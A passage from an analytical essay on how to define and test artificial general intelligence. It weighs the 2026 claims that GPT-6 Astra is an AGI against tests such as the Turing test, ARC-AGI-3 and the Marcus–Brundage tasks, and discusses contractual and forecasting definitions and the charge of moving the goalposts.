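Chen's group accepts success on existing tests, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues want the system to cope with tasks nobody prepared it for. They differ because Chen's group assumes measurement invariance, here the idea that an olympiad medal is evidence of much the same ability in a machine as in a person, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject it.

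The philosopher Tim Maudlin defended the denial in a comment on Daily Nous. In principle, a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could do any task that involves only typing, and nobody would call it intelligent. When a person types the same replies, we also know that a human brain produced them. Maudlin thinks it is rational, not biased, to consider what we know about how a machine works.

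He is right that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. But he accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so a tester can rule it out in practice. A system that has stored many answers and can adapt them slightly is a more realistic worry. It should do much worse on tasks that are really new, and a tester can check this without looking inside the system.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' own evidence supports this approach. In a study they describe, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as people, but they were confident where people withheld judgment because the evidence was thin or conflicting. A test that scored confidence would have detected the difference. Further tests on the pigeons would likewise have shown that they could do little else. Much of the dispute is therefore about how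 broad the tests should be, and researchers could make progress by giving models new tasks.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite studies from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but those studies predate the models Chen's group had in mind. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity growth depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

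The definition creates a problem for Chen's group, because "almost all" human cognitive tasks include far more than conversation and hard exam questions. A few months before the essay, GPT-5 had scored zero on storing long-term memories, which nearly every adult can do. Chen's group could reply that people with amnesia, such as Molaison, are still intelligent, but those people don't meet the definition, so this reply would abandon it. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen's group made a similar shift when it defined AGI by what humans can do and then dismissed the demand for physical abilities as a bias in favour of humans.

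They also reject the objection that models need far more examples than children to learn a concept. They point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, however, the faster learner is more intelligent. ARC Prize's definition of AGI likewise requires a system to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can.

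### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a briefing that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. In a later interview, he said he personally thought "we're there". On 6 September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

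AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had given definitions before, but they changed. HotNews.ro's *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”* reports that in 2023 he described AGI as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence, and in 2026 he talked about a system that could build a company. Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) reported in March that Huang had already announced AGI, and if it existed then, Astra can't have brought it in September.

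Nvidia sold the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and Huang's post mentioned that another 400,000 were about to come online. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* treated the post largely as an advertisement. A financial interest is a good reason to ask for the missing definition, though it doesn't make a claim false.

The first step of the procedure rules out one piece of evidence. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society says that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, it shows what OpenAI's models can do together, but not that Astra could have found it.

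Astra's reported results also changed around the launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft for journalists listed 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page had 99.9%. The two scores match ARC Prize's results for two levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better one. The difference is tiny here, but choosing the best of several runs could matter a lot when a score is near the pass mark. OpenAI also changed Astra's published hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back.

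In the table below, "never tested" means that there seems to be no public result for Astra itself.

| Definition or test | What Astra would have to do | Verdict | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as a person in a typed conversation | Never tested | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Never tested | AGI Society cites only earlier GPT models |
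| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Never tested | None, and Astra would need a robot body |
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people get paid for | Never tested | 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of office workflows |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Never tested | Ranked lower than GPT-5.6 Sol did on a version of GDPval |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Get full marks on ten abilities | Never tested | The published scores stop at GPT-5 |
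| Human median on every faculty | Exceed it on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties | Never tested | Many of the tests don't exist yet |
| ARC Prize's definition | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people | Never tested | Results on small games only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Match the human baseline | Passed with OpenAI's settings, not passed in the standard harness | 99.9% and 62.7% |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Succeed at eight out of ten | Not passed | Marcus estimates one or two |
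| Expert tier of the *Nature* essay | Solve expert problems in several fields and reason competently | Passed, if earlier models did | 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier |

No rule in the table clearly dates AGI's arrival to September 2026. The expert tier is lenient enough to admit Astra, but Chen's group had already admitted earlier models in February. Astra did pass ARC-AGI-3, at least in one harness, and earlier models had not. But ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and repeated this after testing Astra. The Next Web (2026) reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't enough evidence yet. For most of the other definitions, nobody has the results needed to decide.

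Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier still. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "We got AGI when we started to have language". Like Morris and colleagues, he separates generality from performance, but he considers even the first large language models general, although they were barely articulate. Goertzel, who tried Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The lack of creativity might be a reason to deny that Astra is generally intelligent, but the first objection hardly is, since most people would also fail a test that required them to do something Goertzel couldn't.

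Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial thing an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but such a failure would refute only the claim that Astra has all human cognitive abilities. OpenAI's definition covers only "most" valuable work, so a system could meet it despite odd failures. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't think Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This is a good reason to call the claim unsupported, but not to call it false, since denying that Astra is an AGI also requires a definition.

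### When one task stands for all the others

The Turing, coffee and employment tests are milestones. A designer picks an achievement that seems to require general intelligence and waits for a machine to reach it. This works only if no narrow system can reach it first. Narrow programs mastered chess, which once seemed to require general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman as an example of how easily the Turing test can mislead. The chatbot reportedly passed by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible, non-expert judges. GPT-4.5's 73% is a far better result, but a strange one, because judges who have to pick the human from a pair should pick a perfect imitation about half of the time. The 73% suggests that they could tell the two apart but had the wrong idea of which one sounded human.

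Agüera y Arcas believes that language is a milestone of this kind, or "AGI-complete". To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world, and it can then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. In people, language is separate from reasoning, so someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics and play chess. He argues that language models don't separate the two so cleanly. But even if he is right about reasoning, fluent models have lacked other abilities, such as long-term memory, so a tester would have to check for those separately.

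For a bet at the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on a list of ten tasks instead of a single one. According to AGI Society, they would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three others are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries.

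A system that did the other seven tasks perfectly would still need one of these three to reach eight. Almost nobody could pass, so the test fails the fourth step of the procedure, and falling short is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. This doesn't matter for the bet, which has clear tasks and a pass mark that both men accepted in advance.

The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reports that, when Astra launched, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus later estimated Astra might succeed at one or two. One of the tasks is to convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which is close to what Astra did with the Navier–Stokes proof. The verdict of "not passed" therefore rests on the judgement of a well-known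 sceptic, and an independent trial of all ten tasks would be better evidence.

### When money depends on the definition

In 2019, OpenAI began licensing what it called its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so for several years the two companies had a financial reason to determine when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how they tried to do so.

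The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too vague for a contract. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed instead on a threshold of $100 billion in profits, based on the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. But the reported wording required only the ability to generate that money, and the companies could have argued over whether a system had that ability long before the profits appeared.

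In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to let neither of them decide. The panel could settle a dispute between them, but the announcement didn't include the criteria it would use, so outsiders can't predict or check its verdict.

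In February 2026, a joint statement from OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. The companies amended the agreement again in April. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

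When Brockman said in September that AGI was here, Microsoft's payments and licence no longer seemed to depend on whether he was right. The two companies had sensibly replaced a disputed concept in their contract with dates and a sum of money, which anyone can check, but this didn't settle what AGI is.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have brought the problem back. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. GeekWire later found that Amazon's filings require it to buy its remaining shares if a certain milestone occurs, but the milestone's definition is blacked out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two companies have a precise rule or whether it involves AGI.

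### When a forecast depends on it

Forecasters need a definition of AGI because someone eventually has to decide who was right. The forecasting site Metaculus has two main questions about the arrival of AGI, each with its own list of tests.

For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver award in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest
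- score at least 90% on a set of questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus fixed these rules years before today's models existed, so it couldn't have chosen them to suit those models' results. But fixed rules can become hard to apply. The Loebner Prize no longer runs. A company that trains a model on much of the internet may not know how many SAT exams were in the training data. AI companies also have little reason to test a new model on a game from 1984. So a system could be capable of everything on the list long before anyone proves it.

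The other question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, and succeed on programming problems. The system must also average 90% on a large set of knowledge questions, with at least 75% in every subject. The model car matters most because assembling it requires control of a robot, so Astra could excel at everything people do on a computer and still not meet the standard.

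The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, leaves out mainly physical work but sets a much higher standard for the rest. Under its definition, an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which no human could come close to doing. This standard resembles the "Expert" level in Levels of AGI, but requires "every occupation" instead of "most tasks". A system that beat 95% of professionals in every such occupation except translation, where it beat only 85%, would not qualify.

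That may be a good definition for forecasting the effect on jobs. But a forecaster who expects AGI in that sense to take decades doesn't necessarily disagree with Chen's group, who think AGI is already here. They may expect the same machines and use the word "AGI" to mean different things. Before comparing two forecasts of AGI, a reader should check whether both could be right.

### Moving the goalposts or correcting the test

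Defenders of AI often complain that critics change the standard for intelligence once AI meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess stopped counting as a sign of real thought after Deep Blue won, and how the press barely noticed when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as mechanical once a machine has it, so that humans can remain special. A friend of the article's author thought most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike.

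Perhaps they would, but they would have been judging from experience with people. Someone in 1995 who had a fluent conversation with a stranger could safely assume the stranger would remember it the next day. If they had a conversation like that with a machine and later learned that it remembered nothing, they could reasonably decide it was less humanlike than they had thought.

If a machine passes a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure, a critic who then drops the test is correcting it. If the machine does have the ability and the critic adds another requirement anyway, the critic is moving the goalposts. To tell which has happened, a tester can check whether a pass predicts the other results it should, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended for psychological tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who pass a test go on to solve about 75% of a fresh set of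 related tasks. If a machine passes and then solves 20%, the test doesn't indicate the same ability in machines, and the critic is right to drop it. If the machine solves 75%, the critic needs some other reason to drop the test.

The fresh tasks have to be fair. The tester should choose them before seeing how the machine does, and people who passed the original test should be able to do them. Otherwise a critic can always find something the machine can't do. Critics should also say in advance what result on the new tasks would satisfy them.

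By this standard, dropping chess as a test corrected a mistake, because people had expected a chess champion to be intelligent in other ways and Deep Blue could only play chess. The evidence on the Turing test is mixed. Eugene Goostman's success was a good reason to distrust inexpert judges, but GPT-4.5 could also write programs and explain physics, so passing did come with many of the abilities people expected. A critic can still point to the abilities GPT-4.5 lacked, but shouldn't assume it was as limited as Eugene Goostman.

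ARC Prize didn't move the goalposts when it declined to call Astra an AGI, because it had announced beforehand what a high score wouldn't show. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even when they solved a game. In OpenAI's harness, Astra usually needed fewer. For its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and innovate in open-ended ways. Those abilities are worth measuring, but most people would probably fail such tests too. Requiring them for AGI would move the goalposts by replacing the ordinary person with an exceptional one as the standard.

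Forrester makes this accusation against Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. The accusation is only partly fair, because Marcus and Brundage chose those tasks well before Astra existed. But Marcus could have used either standard, and he used the one that hardly any human could meet. It would be fairer to report Astra's results on both, once someone has tested it on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*.

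People can also lower the standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen's group of doing this by treating success on tests as if it were what AGI had always meant, and Huang's changing definitions are open to the same criticism. Here too, someone who proposes an easier standard should show that systems meeting it can also do the other things people expect of a general intelligence, on tasks the proposer didn't choose after seeing the results.
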